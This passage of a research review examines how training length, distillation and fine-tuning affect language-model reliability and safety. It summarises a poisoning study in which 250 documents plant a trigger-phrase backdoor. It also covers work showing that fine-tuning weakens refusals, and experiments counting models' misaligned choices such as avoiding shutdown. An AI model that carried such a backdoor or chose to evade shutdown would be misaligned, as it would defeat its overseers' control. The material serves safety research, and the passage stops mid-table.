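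After training on 2 to 4 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly repeated itself. With further training, it gave more correct items and repeated itself less, but it also made more things up. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and the OLMo models changed in the same way.

Severe under-training therefore makes a base model more repetitive, at least when it has run out of things it knows. OPT-175B's loops could have the same cause, although it had seen far more text than these early checkpoints. But later checkpoints have also used more compute and are better models in general. Larger Pythia models also repeated less than smaller ones, despite being trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Both results make sense if repetition depends on how good the model is, rather than on the ratio of tokens to parameters.

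Single outputs followed the same sequence, with a model usually listing correct items first, then inventing some, and finally repeating itself. Choosing tokens more randomly reduced the repetition but produced more invented items. This is worse for users, who can easily see a loop but may not notice a false item.

When Ivgi and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all the models invented more facts than they did without that instruction.

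### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which gives them more chances to get stuck. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models problems from the AIME, a school mathematics contest, and collected 20 responses to each. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens (words or word pieces) appeared at least 20 times. The table gives results for six of the models when they always chose the most likely token.

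| Model | Trained to imitate | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | (teacher) | 4% |

A student that imitated QwQ-32B perfectly would loop no more often than QwQ-32B does, so the extra loops must come from something the students failed to learn.

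Pipis and colleagues explain how a failure to learn can turn into a loop. Suppose a student model is learning to imitate a teacher that, at some point in a proof, takes the correct next step 70 per cent of the time and restates the problem 30 per cent of the time. Restating is easy to imitate, but if the student can't tell the correct step from four other plausible ones, it does best in training by spreading the 70 per cent evenly over all five, at 14 per cent each. Restating the problem is then the most likely single step. A student that always takes the most likely step restates the problem, arrives back at the same point and restates it again.

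In general, if the teacher makes the easy move with probability p, and the student confuses the right move with others so that it has n candidates, the student loops when

p > (1 − p)/n

The researchers built this situation into a path-finding puzzle with five routes and trained a model of about 85 million parameters on it. When the model always took the most likely step, it reached the goal in 5 per cent of attempts, compared with the 20 per cent expected from picking a route at random.

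They found two other causes. The first is that the model developed slight but persistent biases towards some routes, even in a version of the puzzle where every route was equally good. Its first choice was the same on 80 per cent of successive visits to the junction, so it kept going down the same dead ends. The second is that loops strengthen themselves, because each repetition a model writes raises the probability it gives to the next. In the puzzle, one looping example in every thousand training examples was enough to produce this effect.

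One of their tests shows compounding error directly. They cut off a student's attempt at a problem where the student first contradicted itself, and had the teacher continue. The teacher found the mistake and solved the problem every time. When they cut the attempt off later, after the student had repeated itself for a while, the teacher got stuck in the same loop in all five tries.

Raising the temperature removes most loops, but it doesn't teach the student model the step it failed to learn. At high temperatures, the students still needed much longer reasoning than their teacher.

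Pipis and colleagues suggest that a student may fail to learn a step because it has too few parameters or too little training. In the puzzle, models overrated the easy move early in training. Their comparison of real models, however, varies only size. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped twice as often as the 32-billion-parameter one. If both had similar amounts of pre-training text, as is usual within a family, the smaller model had about 20 times as many tokens per parameter, so too few parameters, rather than too few tokens, would explain its extra looping.

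Post-training also affects looping a great deal. Microsoft's Phi-4 hardly looped, but Phi-4-reasoning, the same model after training on worked examples of reasoning, looped in 43 per cent of responses. The two share their pre-training, so the difference can't come from tokens per parameter. These examples contain a lot of restating and backtracking, which gives a model more opportunities to loop.

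### Consistent and random errors

If someone runs the same prompt again, an error may come back or disappear. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two cases with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that recurs on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. The term refers to inconsistent results, so a model can have high error-incoherence and still write clear prose.

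Consider a question with two possible answers, put to a model ten times. Using squared error, one of the versions of the formula that they tried, the results are:

| Right answers out of ten | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 80% |

The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tests covered science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that were random.

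Harder questions lead to longer responses, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the responses to each question were divided into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had a clearly higher random share, even though its accuracy was about the same. This fits the idea that small deviations accumulate, though the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism.

Size had a less consistent effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, the random share of their errors fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to get rid of random failures.

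The rise on hard questions is less worrying than it sounds, because some of the larger models' apparent inconsistency could come from starting to get right some questions that smaller models always got wrong. In the table above, a model that improves from never being right to being right half the time goes from 0 to 50 per cent random error.

These results can't separate the effect of model size from that of training length either. The Qwen3 models were all trained on the same amount of text, so any trend with size is also a trend with tokens per parameter.

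Random errors are easier to correct than systematic ones. In one experiment, averaging several o4-mini answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but didn't change bias. An agent can't average its attempts once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

### Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens, the under-trained vocabulary items mentioned in the first section, show the clearest link between too little training and bizarre output. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which inspired the title of Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024).

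A token's input embedding is the set of weights that represents it in a prompt. In many models, training adjusts these weights only when the token appears, while weight decay keeps shrinking all embeddings. The embedding of a token that never appears therefore ends up close to zero. Land and Bartolo used this to find tokens that might be under-trained, then prompted the model to repeat each one. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability always stayed below 1 per cent where an ordinary token would have been almost certain.

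Typically, between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the tokens in a vocabulary failed the test. The training data for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model is public, so each token's appearances could be counted. The embedding measurements followed those counts closely, from tokens the model had never seen to the most common ones.

The effects of glitch tokens resemble the failures seen in long outputs. Given many of these tokens, OpenAI's models before GPT-4o either produced unrelated text and then failed to distinguish it from what the user had typed, or repeated themselves. GPT-4o's new vocabulary has its own glitch tokens, including phrases that apparently come from Chinese advertisements and a character that seems to make the model end its output.

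Glitch tokens isolate the effect of under-training better than any comparison between whole models, because glitch and ordinary tokens share a network and a training run. They differ mainly in how often they appeared in training. The case is very narrow, though, since the rest of the network is well trained and works normally until a glitch token appears.

Llama 3 8B had 556 confirmed glitch tokens despite heavy over-training. Using the same text to build the vocabulary and train the model matters more. GPT-NeoX 20B's developers used one collection for both, and the model had 10 glitch tokens. The OLMo model, which reused that vocabulary but trained on other text, had 178.

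Land and Bartolo traced several glitch tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to a single document that repeated a long string of dummy Latin to demonstrate variable names in Java. Developers can avoid most such tokens by building the vocabulary from text representative of the training data and checking the vocabulary after a small trial run.

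## Distillation: small models trained to imitate larger ones

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. The student is usually small so that it is cheap to run. The reasoning models that looped much more often than their teachers were students of this kind. A student typically has fewer parameters than its teacher and many more training tokens per parameter, and it learned some of its behaviour by imitation. Any of these differences could make it less reliable.

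### Probabilities or written answers

A student can learn from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. In ordinary pre-training, the student would learn only from the one token that came next in the text. Here it learns from the whole list, with the loss

−(0.6 ln q₁ + 0.3 ln q₂ + 0.1 ln q₃)

where the q's are the student's own probabilities. The loss is lowest when they match the teacher's. Every position in the text therefore teaches the student which alternatives were plausible and how plausible each one was.

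A student can also learn from the teacher's written answers, by fine-tuning on them like any other text. Even outsiders who can't see the teacher's probabilities can do this. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 distillations by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written by its much larger R1.

Small distilled models are usually trained far past the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, because developers use distillation on top of over-training. For example, the 8-billion-parameter R1 distillation started from Llama 3.1 8B, which was already heavily over-trained. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes over-training and distillation as successive responses to the cost of running large models.

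### How the teacher affects the student's loss

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. The researchers fitted the results with

student's loss = L + G × (2243/N^0.321 + 24181/D^0.637)^0.764

L is the teacher's loss, N is the student's parameter count, and D is the number of tokens the student learns from. G measures how hard the teacher is to imitate, which rises as the teacher gets better and falls as the student becomes a stronger learner.

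The teacher's size and training length affect the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. A large, lightly trained teacher and a small, heavily trained one with the same loss produce students that are equally good as measured by loss. The small teacher takes less compute to run, so a developer who has to run the teacher on every token the student sees does better with a small, over-trained one.

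The table compares a student with 546 million parameters to a model of the same size that learns from ordinary text. The student's teacher has 1.82 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, for which the fit gives a loss of 2.25. At 20 tokens per parameter, the student's G is 0.066 and the bracketed term is 2.62, so its loss is 2.25 + 0.066 × 2.62 = 2.42.

| Student's tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with distillation |
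|---|---|---|---|
| 11 billion | 20 | 2.51 | 2.42 |
| 110 billion | 200 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 512 billion | 940 | 2.25 | 2.29 |

A distilled student has lower loss at first, but a student trained on ordinary text matches it at about 200 tokens per parameter and then does better. This figure is approximate because the formula's loss predictions can be off by as much as 1 per cent, or about 0.02, and it also depends on the teacher. With the best possible teacher, the two methods eventually reach the same loss, and larger students benefit from distillation for longer.

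The table leaves out the compute needed to train the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training is the better use of compute if a developer has to train a teacher for a single student. Distillation is the better use when the teacher already exists or will have other uses, and the student's training run is not too long. Developers most often use distillation for heavily over-trained models, but because these have long training runs, distillation improves their loss the least.

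### When a better teacher makes a worse student

A stronger teacher usually helps, but past a certain point the student gets worse as the teacher improves. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues proved that it can occur in a much simpler kind of learner than a language model.

Suppose the target has four components, each of strength 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. The teacher can give each component some strength, but the squares of those strengths can add up to at most 2. A narrow teacher that learns only two components gets both exactly right and has a loss of 2 from the two it lacks. A broad teacher that learns all four equally can give each a strength of only 0.71, but its loss is 0.34.

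A student that can represent only the first two components gets both right if it copies the narrow teacher, and its loss is 2. If it copies the broad teacher, it learns 0.71 for each, and its loss is 2.17. The broad teacher is the better model, but it used part of its budget on components the student can't represent, which left less for the two it can.

The earlier paper *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) looked for a rule that gives the best teacher size for a given student size. Busbridge and colleagues treat such a rule as a special case that holds for compute-optimal teachers. In a toy problem, they kept the teacher's size fixed and trained it on more data, and the student eventually got worse, so longer training alone can make a teacher too good for its student.

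### What students learn about confidence

Busbridge and colleagues also measured calibration, using each model's confidence in its most likely next token. The teachers were well calibrated, with errors of 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. Students with 198 million parameters were also well calibrated when trained on the teacher's full probabilities, but became overconfident when trained only on the teacher's most likely token.

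The three-token example shows why. If the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities, its target for the first token is 60 per cent. If it learns only from the teacher's top choice, the target is 100 per cent, even though the teacher gave that token only 60 per cent.

Increasing training from 20 tokens per parameter to about 650 improved calibration in the students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities and worsened it in those that learned only the teacher's top choice. This is one of the few experiments that vary training length while keeping the model's size and teacher the same. Over-training did not harm calibration by itself in this experiment, but it made the effect of a bad target worse.

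Most distilled chatbots learn from written answers, which lie somewhere between these cases. If the teacher picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, the first token appears in about 60 per cent of the examples, and the student can learn that probability. If the developer makes the teacher choose likelier tokens, or keeps only its best answers, the examples come closer to showing only the preferred choices.

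Even full probabilities help only if they are well calibrated. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a teacher that averaged 74.5 per cent confidence on multiple-choice questions but answered 44.7 per cent correctly. A student trained on its output probabilities averaged 48 per cent confidence and 26.6 per cent accuracy. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the teacher's internal activity and used the classifier's better-calibrated probabilities to train a new student. This student averaged 35.5 per cent confidence and 29.4 per cent accuracy, so most of the first student's overconfidence had come from the teacher's output probabilities.

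### Style without substance

A student model can imitate its teacher's style without acquiring its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of mostly ChatGPT conversations. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

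Tests of knowledge gave a different picture. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation made both models less factually accurate, while the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. Using a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues also repeat earlier researchers' warning that training a student model to state facts it hasn't already learned teaches it to guess.

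Imitation did make the students stay on task much better than their base models. They also produced less toxic text, because they had learned to refuse requests as ChatGPT does. Imitation can teach both behaviours without adding to a student's knowledge.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) concludes that distilling long written reasoning teaches a student model how to structure step-by-step work rather than teaching it facts, and that it succeeds even when some of the teacher's reasoning is flawed. According to *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), copying this structure improves small models' reasoning more than reinforcement learning does. But a student can also copy the outward signs of checking its work. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 that wrote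 "Wait..." as if reconsidering and then kept its original answer.

### Solving a problem under added constraints

Users often want a correct answer in a particular form. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking for that form makes models less likely to answer correctly. They collected problems that a model had solved and extracted five constraints that each answer met, one each on length, keywords, style, method and structure. They then added these constraints to the problem and asked the model again. Their metric, SustainScore, is the percentage of these problems that the model still solves.

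In one case, the task was to find how many crabs three people have in total. The answer had to have at least 18 sentences, use clear headings and avoid the word "metal". Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out the three numbers, 40, 36 and 46, but added them up to 86 instead of 122.

Qi and colleagues compared three kinds of post-training on 1,000 mathematics problems. The models in the middle column are R1 distillations.

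| Family and size | Tuned on direct answers | Tuned on long reasoning | Reinforcement learning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 65.3 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 87.2 | 75.2 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 90.3 | 88.8 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.8 | 92.2 | 95.8 |

The distilled models scored 3 to 13 points below the models trained by reinforcement learning. In the Llama family, they were also clearly worse than the models tuned on direct answers, but the differences among the Qwen models were small enough to be due to chance.

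Qi and colleagues call these observations preliminary, and there are several reasons to be careful with them. Rewording a problem to make it longer, without adding any constraint, lowered six models' scores by 2 to 7 points, compared with 9 to 14 points when constraints were added. SustainScore therefore partly measures sensitivity to any change in the prompt. The tests also limited every output to 8,192 tokens, which could penalise models that reason at length. Reasoning models often failed by giving the right answer in the wrong format, whereas models that answered directly more often made mistakes in the reasoning.

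The pattern doesn't hold outside mathematics. On programming, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model kept 92.1 per cent of its successes, against 55.9 per cent for the model tuned on direct answers and 50.0 per cent for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. On questions that require combining several facts, the distilled model did worst, keeping 62.4 per cent, against 76.4 per cent for the direct-answer model and 74.1 per cent for QwQ-32B.

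Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a model follows instructions either. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, the R1 distillations scored 4 to 14 points below the models tuned on direct answers. But the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning in the table scored 52.8, compared with 82.4 for the distillation. Developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model to produce it, so little in its training taught it to follow word limits and formats.

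### Learning from the student's own attempts

A student that imitates finished answers gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation provides it by having the student write and the teacher grade. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual reward for each token:

reward = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

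If the student gives its token a probability of 20 per cent and the teacher gives it 5 per cent, the reward is −1.39. If the teacher gives it 40 per cent, the reward is +0.69. This corrects the student where it goes wrong, which limits the build-up of errors over a long output.

Developers can apply the method at several stages. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) uses it in mid-training, where the student writes continuations of up to 512 tokens and a teacher scores them. A model can also be its own teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of self-distillation in which a copy of the model is given extra information, such as a worked solution, and grades the attempts that the student made without it.

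That extra information can damage calibration. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that on-policy distillation raised accuracy but left models severely overconfident. The teacher's confidence is justified because it has seen the solution, but the student learns to express the same confidence without having seen it. To correct this, they had the student attempt each question several times and trained it to report its success rate as its confidence. A student that succeeds in six attempts out of ten learns to report 60 per cent confidence. In their experiments, this greatly improved calibration and kept accuracy competitive.

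Few studies have tested whether calibration survives distillation in agents, which take many actions in a row. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a student's mistakes lead it into situations its teacher would never have reached, where confidence estimates fitted to the teacher tend to be too high.

### Size, training length or imitation

To isolate the effect of imitation, researchers need to compare models that differ only in post-training. The 32-billion-parameter models in the Qwen2.5 family come closest to this. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* reports that the distilled model recalled facts consistently less well than the reasoning model, and on some tests less well than the base model. Size and pre-training length can't easily explain this. But *ReJump* (2025), which compares the R1 distillation with QwQ-32B,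 notes that the two may have had very different post-training data and training times.

Imitation seems to matter less in the smallest models. At 1.5 billion parameters, the R1 distillation and the model tuned on direct answers had almost identical SustainScores of about 65. Both kinds of model improved steadily with size and reached about 92 at 32 billion parameters. So most of the smallest distilled model's brittleness on this test probably comes from something it shares with other small models.

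That could be its size or its training length. As with the looping students, the smallest model was probably also trained on far more tokens per parameter than the largest. The same problem affects *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025). When the researchers blocked words such as "wait", distilled Qwen3 models lost accuracy on hard problems, while a model trained by reinforcement learning did not. The distilled models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the other had 32 billion, and they also differed in training length and method.

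To separate the effect of model size from that of training length, researchers would need to fine-tune several pre-training checkpoints of one small model on the same teacher's answers and test them under the same constraints. Comparing the results with reinforcement learning on the same checkpoints would show whether long pre-training makes imitation in particular more brittle. None of the studies of instruction-following in distilled models has done this.

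## Whether longer pre-training makes safety training easier to undo

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after pre-training, and later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new examples have nothing to do with safety. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) claims that further tuning makes a tuned model drift back towards its pre-trained behaviour, a tendency it calls elasticity, and that this drift is stronger in models with more parameters or more pre-training text. If this is right, over-training makes a model's safety training less durable, but so does using the same compute to train a larger model.

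### The compression argument

Predicting text and compressing it are equivalent tasks. If a model assigns probability p to the next token, storing that token takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. The lower a model's loss on a text, the fewer bits it takes to store the text.

Ji and colleagues treat the tuned model as a single compressor for three collections: the pre-training text, a much smaller set of safety examples, and a still smaller set of later fine-tuning examples. Each collection counts in proportion to its size. They then work out what happens when the third collection grows slightly:

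change on safety examples ≈ constant × (pre-training size / safety size) × change on pre-training text

Suppose the pre-training text has 10 trillion tokens and the safety examples have 1 billion, a ratio of 10,000. If the constant is 1, fine-tuning that changes the compression of the pre-training text by 0.00001 bits per token changes the compression of the safety examples by 0.1 bits per token. Doubling the pre-training text doubles the ratio. Ji and colleagues compare the pre-training text to a stiff spring and the safety examples to a soft one, joined end to end so that the same pull stretches the soft spring much further.

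The argument has two weaknesses. Ji and colleagues treat the model as if it had learned all three collections together, but fine-tuning comes last, and the latest examples can affect behaviour out of proportion to their number. They also define their measure as a constant minus the compression rate, so a rise should mean better compression, but they interpret it as worse compression. The support for elasticity therefore comes mainly from their experiments.

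### Tuning models back and forth

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained each checkpoint to imitate the answers of an earlier or a later one. Imitating an earlier checkpoint gave a lower training loss than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. But this may simply be because the earlier checkpoints' answers are easier to predict.

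In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested what they call rebound. They tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind (safe answers or positive film reviews), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models tuned on more examples of the first kind scored higher after the first round, but their scores fell faster in the second round and ended up lower. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues think it slowed because the models were by then close to their pre-trained behaviour.

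Ji and colleagues repeated this with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the larger models declined faster at first. To vary the amount of pre-training, they used two sets of checkpoints of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. One set was trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, or about 1,800 to 2,700 per parameter, and the other on 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion. In both sets, checkpoints with more pre-training declined faster at first. They show these results only as curves and don't state how large the differences were.

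TinyLlama has the same drawback as OLMo-1B, since its checkpoints come from one run with a falling learning rate. Its developers also made about three passes over roughly a trillion tokens, so the last checkpoints had seen the same text more times. The compression argument depends on the size of the dataset, so it gives little reason to expect a difference between 2 and 3 trillion tokens, and any real difference probably has another cause.

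### A pull back or general fragility

Springer and colleagues found that longer pre-training makes a model lose more of its pre-trained abilities in fine-tuning. Both this and a strong tendency to revert to pre-trained behaviour can be true, despite seeming contradictory, if safety training is much less robust than what the model learned before it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that fine-tuning lowers a briefly pre-trained model's scores by 1 point on a test of general knowledge and 20 points on a test of refusals, and lowers a long-trained model's scores by 3 and 40 points. The long-trained model loses more on both tests, but it still keeps most of its knowledge while losing much of its safety training.

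However, the rebound results could occur without any pull back towards pre-trained behaviour. The second round of examples directly trained the models to produce unsafe answers or negative reviews, and a model that learns quickly would change quickly in response, whatever it had learned in pre-training.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation in which pre-training plays no special part. They split the effect of each fine-tuning step into a driving force, which comes from the new examples, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current output. In the simplest case,

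rebound = −p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the probability of an acceptable answer, a measures how narrowly the model's acceptable answers are concentrated, and b does the same for its unacceptable ones. (Each is a sum of squared probabilities, so it is 1 for a single stock answer and 0.1 for ten equally likely ones.)

Take a model that refuses harmful requests 90 per cent of the time and has ten equally likely harmful replies for the rest.

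| Refusal rate | Refusals | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | ten equally likely wordings | −0.08 |
| 90% | one stock wording | −0.89 |
| 10% | ten equally likely wordings | +0.08 |

A negative number means a push away from refusing. The push is eleven times as strong with one stock refusal as with ten. In the last row, the model rarely refuses and the push is towards refusing more, so rebound can happen in both directions. In controlled experiments on safety training, Huang and colleagues found changes consistent with narrower tuning data causing a stronger rebound.

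They also found that a model that had lost its safety training relearned it faster than it had first learned it. The earlier training must have left traces, so the model can't have simply returned to its pre-trained state.

Individual fine-tuning examples also differ in how much they weaken safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that examples whose target answers are far from what the aligned model would predict contribute disproportionately to the return to pre-trained behaviour. The same 500 examples could therefore weaken safety training more in one TinyLlama checkpoint than in another.

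To distinguish a pull from general fragility, researchers could train one model to several token counts, with a full learning-rate decay each time, and give every version the same safety training. They would then fine-tune each version on text unrelated to safety, adjusting the step size so that the weights of all versions moved equally far. A pull should make the answers more like those the model gave before safety training, and this effect should be stronger after longer pre-training. General fragility should change the answers without moving them consistently in that direction. Researchers could also run the test on models that already behave safely after pre-training. A pull should then help preserve the safe behaviour, whereas general fragility would still put it at risk.

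### Safety data early or late in pre-training

Researchers built such models in two 2026 experiments by adding safety-related text to pre-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, or about 80 per parameter. For some models, about 1 per cent of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. They then asked each model to choose between a safe action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

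| Added documents | After pre-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| AI behaving well | 9% | 9% |
| AI behaving badly | 51% | lower than with none |

(The post-training figures are for a prompt that told the model to be helpful, harmless and honest.)

The good documents had a lasting effect, as Ji and colleagues would expect, but the model trained on the bad documents ended up less misaligned than the model trained without them, despite identical post-training. A pull towards pre-trained behaviour would have made it more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They also found that adding good documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, so a developer can add them at the end of a long run. All these results come from two-option questions,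 which may not predict how a model acts in a real task.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the timing more systematically. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, about 350 per parameter. The models began with safe text only, and the researchers added safety material from the start, after 20 per cent of training, after 60 per cent, or never. The material included examples of refusals and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers.

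They then tested how well the models' safety survived fine-tuning on school mathematics. With ordinary sampling, the model that received safety material after 20 per cent of training was the safest. Before any fine-tuning, the model that had read only safe text was the least safe, so keeping harmful subjects out of the data did not protect it. Introducing safety material from the start of training worked best when text was generated with a method that discards continuations the model itself predicts to be harmful.

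A model that starts seeing safety material earlier also sees more of it, so timing and amount vary together. Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing matters too. Their error bars reflect repeated sampling from the same models, not repeated pre-training, so small differences between start times could be due to chance. Neither experiment varied the total length of pre-training.

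### Poisoned documents and dilution

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that more pre-training text did not protect a model by diluting the malicious documents in it. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter. The training data included a few hundred documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

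The attack needed more than 100 poisoned documents, and 250 were enough at every model size. They made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues trained the other half of the models, all from the two smaller sizes, on about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter, and the attack worked about equally well. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

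This counts against the compression argument's assumption that text influences a model in proportion to its share of the data. But the two cases differ, because clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase and so does little to train away the model's response to it, while ordinary web text contains many replies that compete with a refusal.

The results don't cover the high ratios of training tokens to parameters used for heavily over-trained models. Extra training might weaken the hidden behaviour in those models if the additional text were clean. When Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on clean text only, a similar hidden behaviour slowly weakened. But a long training run on web pages could keep adding new poisoned documents, and a larger collection gives attackers more places to put them. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour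 survives realistic post-training.

Training on more tokens from the same sources doesn't dilute ordinary harmful text either, because the amount of harmful text grows along with everything else.

### Whether longer training makes a model easier to inspect

Developers can also look for problems with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. They measured error as the chance that a probe rates a random false statement as more likely to be true than a random true one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5. With a million labelled statements, the error fell throughout the first stage of OLMo-3's pre-training and again after the later stages.

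| Model | Early in stage one | End of stage one | Released base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.286 | 0.151 | 0.111 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.177 | 0.103 | 0.072 |

Longer training made it easier for a probe to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Some of the improvement probably comes from the model having learned more facts, because the statements concern facts such as which army a man served in, and a probe can't find a fact that the model hasn't learned. Truth is also easier to detect in larger models. Among Qwen2.5 models, each doubling of size cut the error of a more elaborate probe by about 14 per cent. For a fixed compute budget, training on more tokens means using a smaller model, so the two effects work against each other, and these results don't show which is stronger.

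Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, asked how robust such readings are. He trained probes on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B to distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Accuracy reached about 95 per cent by step 4,000 and stayed there. This task depends largely on single words, which may be why accuracy levelled off much sooner than in the test of factual truth.

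He then added noise to the model's activity until each probe failed. After he adjusted for the scale of the activity, the amount of noise needed hardly changed, going from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. The unadjusted amount fell from 18.3 to 4.7, but this doesn't show that longer training made the readings fragile, because the scale of the activity had also changed and the same noise has more effect when the activity is weaker.

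The kind of training text did make a small difference. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned an early checkpoint on fables, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or unrelated prose. Probe accuracy was almost the same in all three cases, but the readings were most fragile after the repeated statements, even with the adjustment for scale. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that narrow tuning data makes safety training easier to reverse.

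## User reports of unreliable frontier models, 2025 and 2026

Researchers could link fragility and forgetting to training length because they knew the size of the models they tested and how many tokens each was trained on. People who use the leading commercial models usually know neither. When a model solves a hard problem and then fails an easy one, they therefore have little basis for calling it under-trained, meaning too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

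Three models with mixed reviews are useful tests of that idea: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (February 2025), Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (July 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) with its update, 6.2 Astra (November 2026). None of the critics named below calls any of these models under-trained, though their complaints could suggest it.

### GPT-4.5: more facts and more guessing

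OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest model. In the system card, a report on safety tests published with the model, OpenAI (2025) compared it with the earlier GPT-4o and with o1, which reasons at length before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
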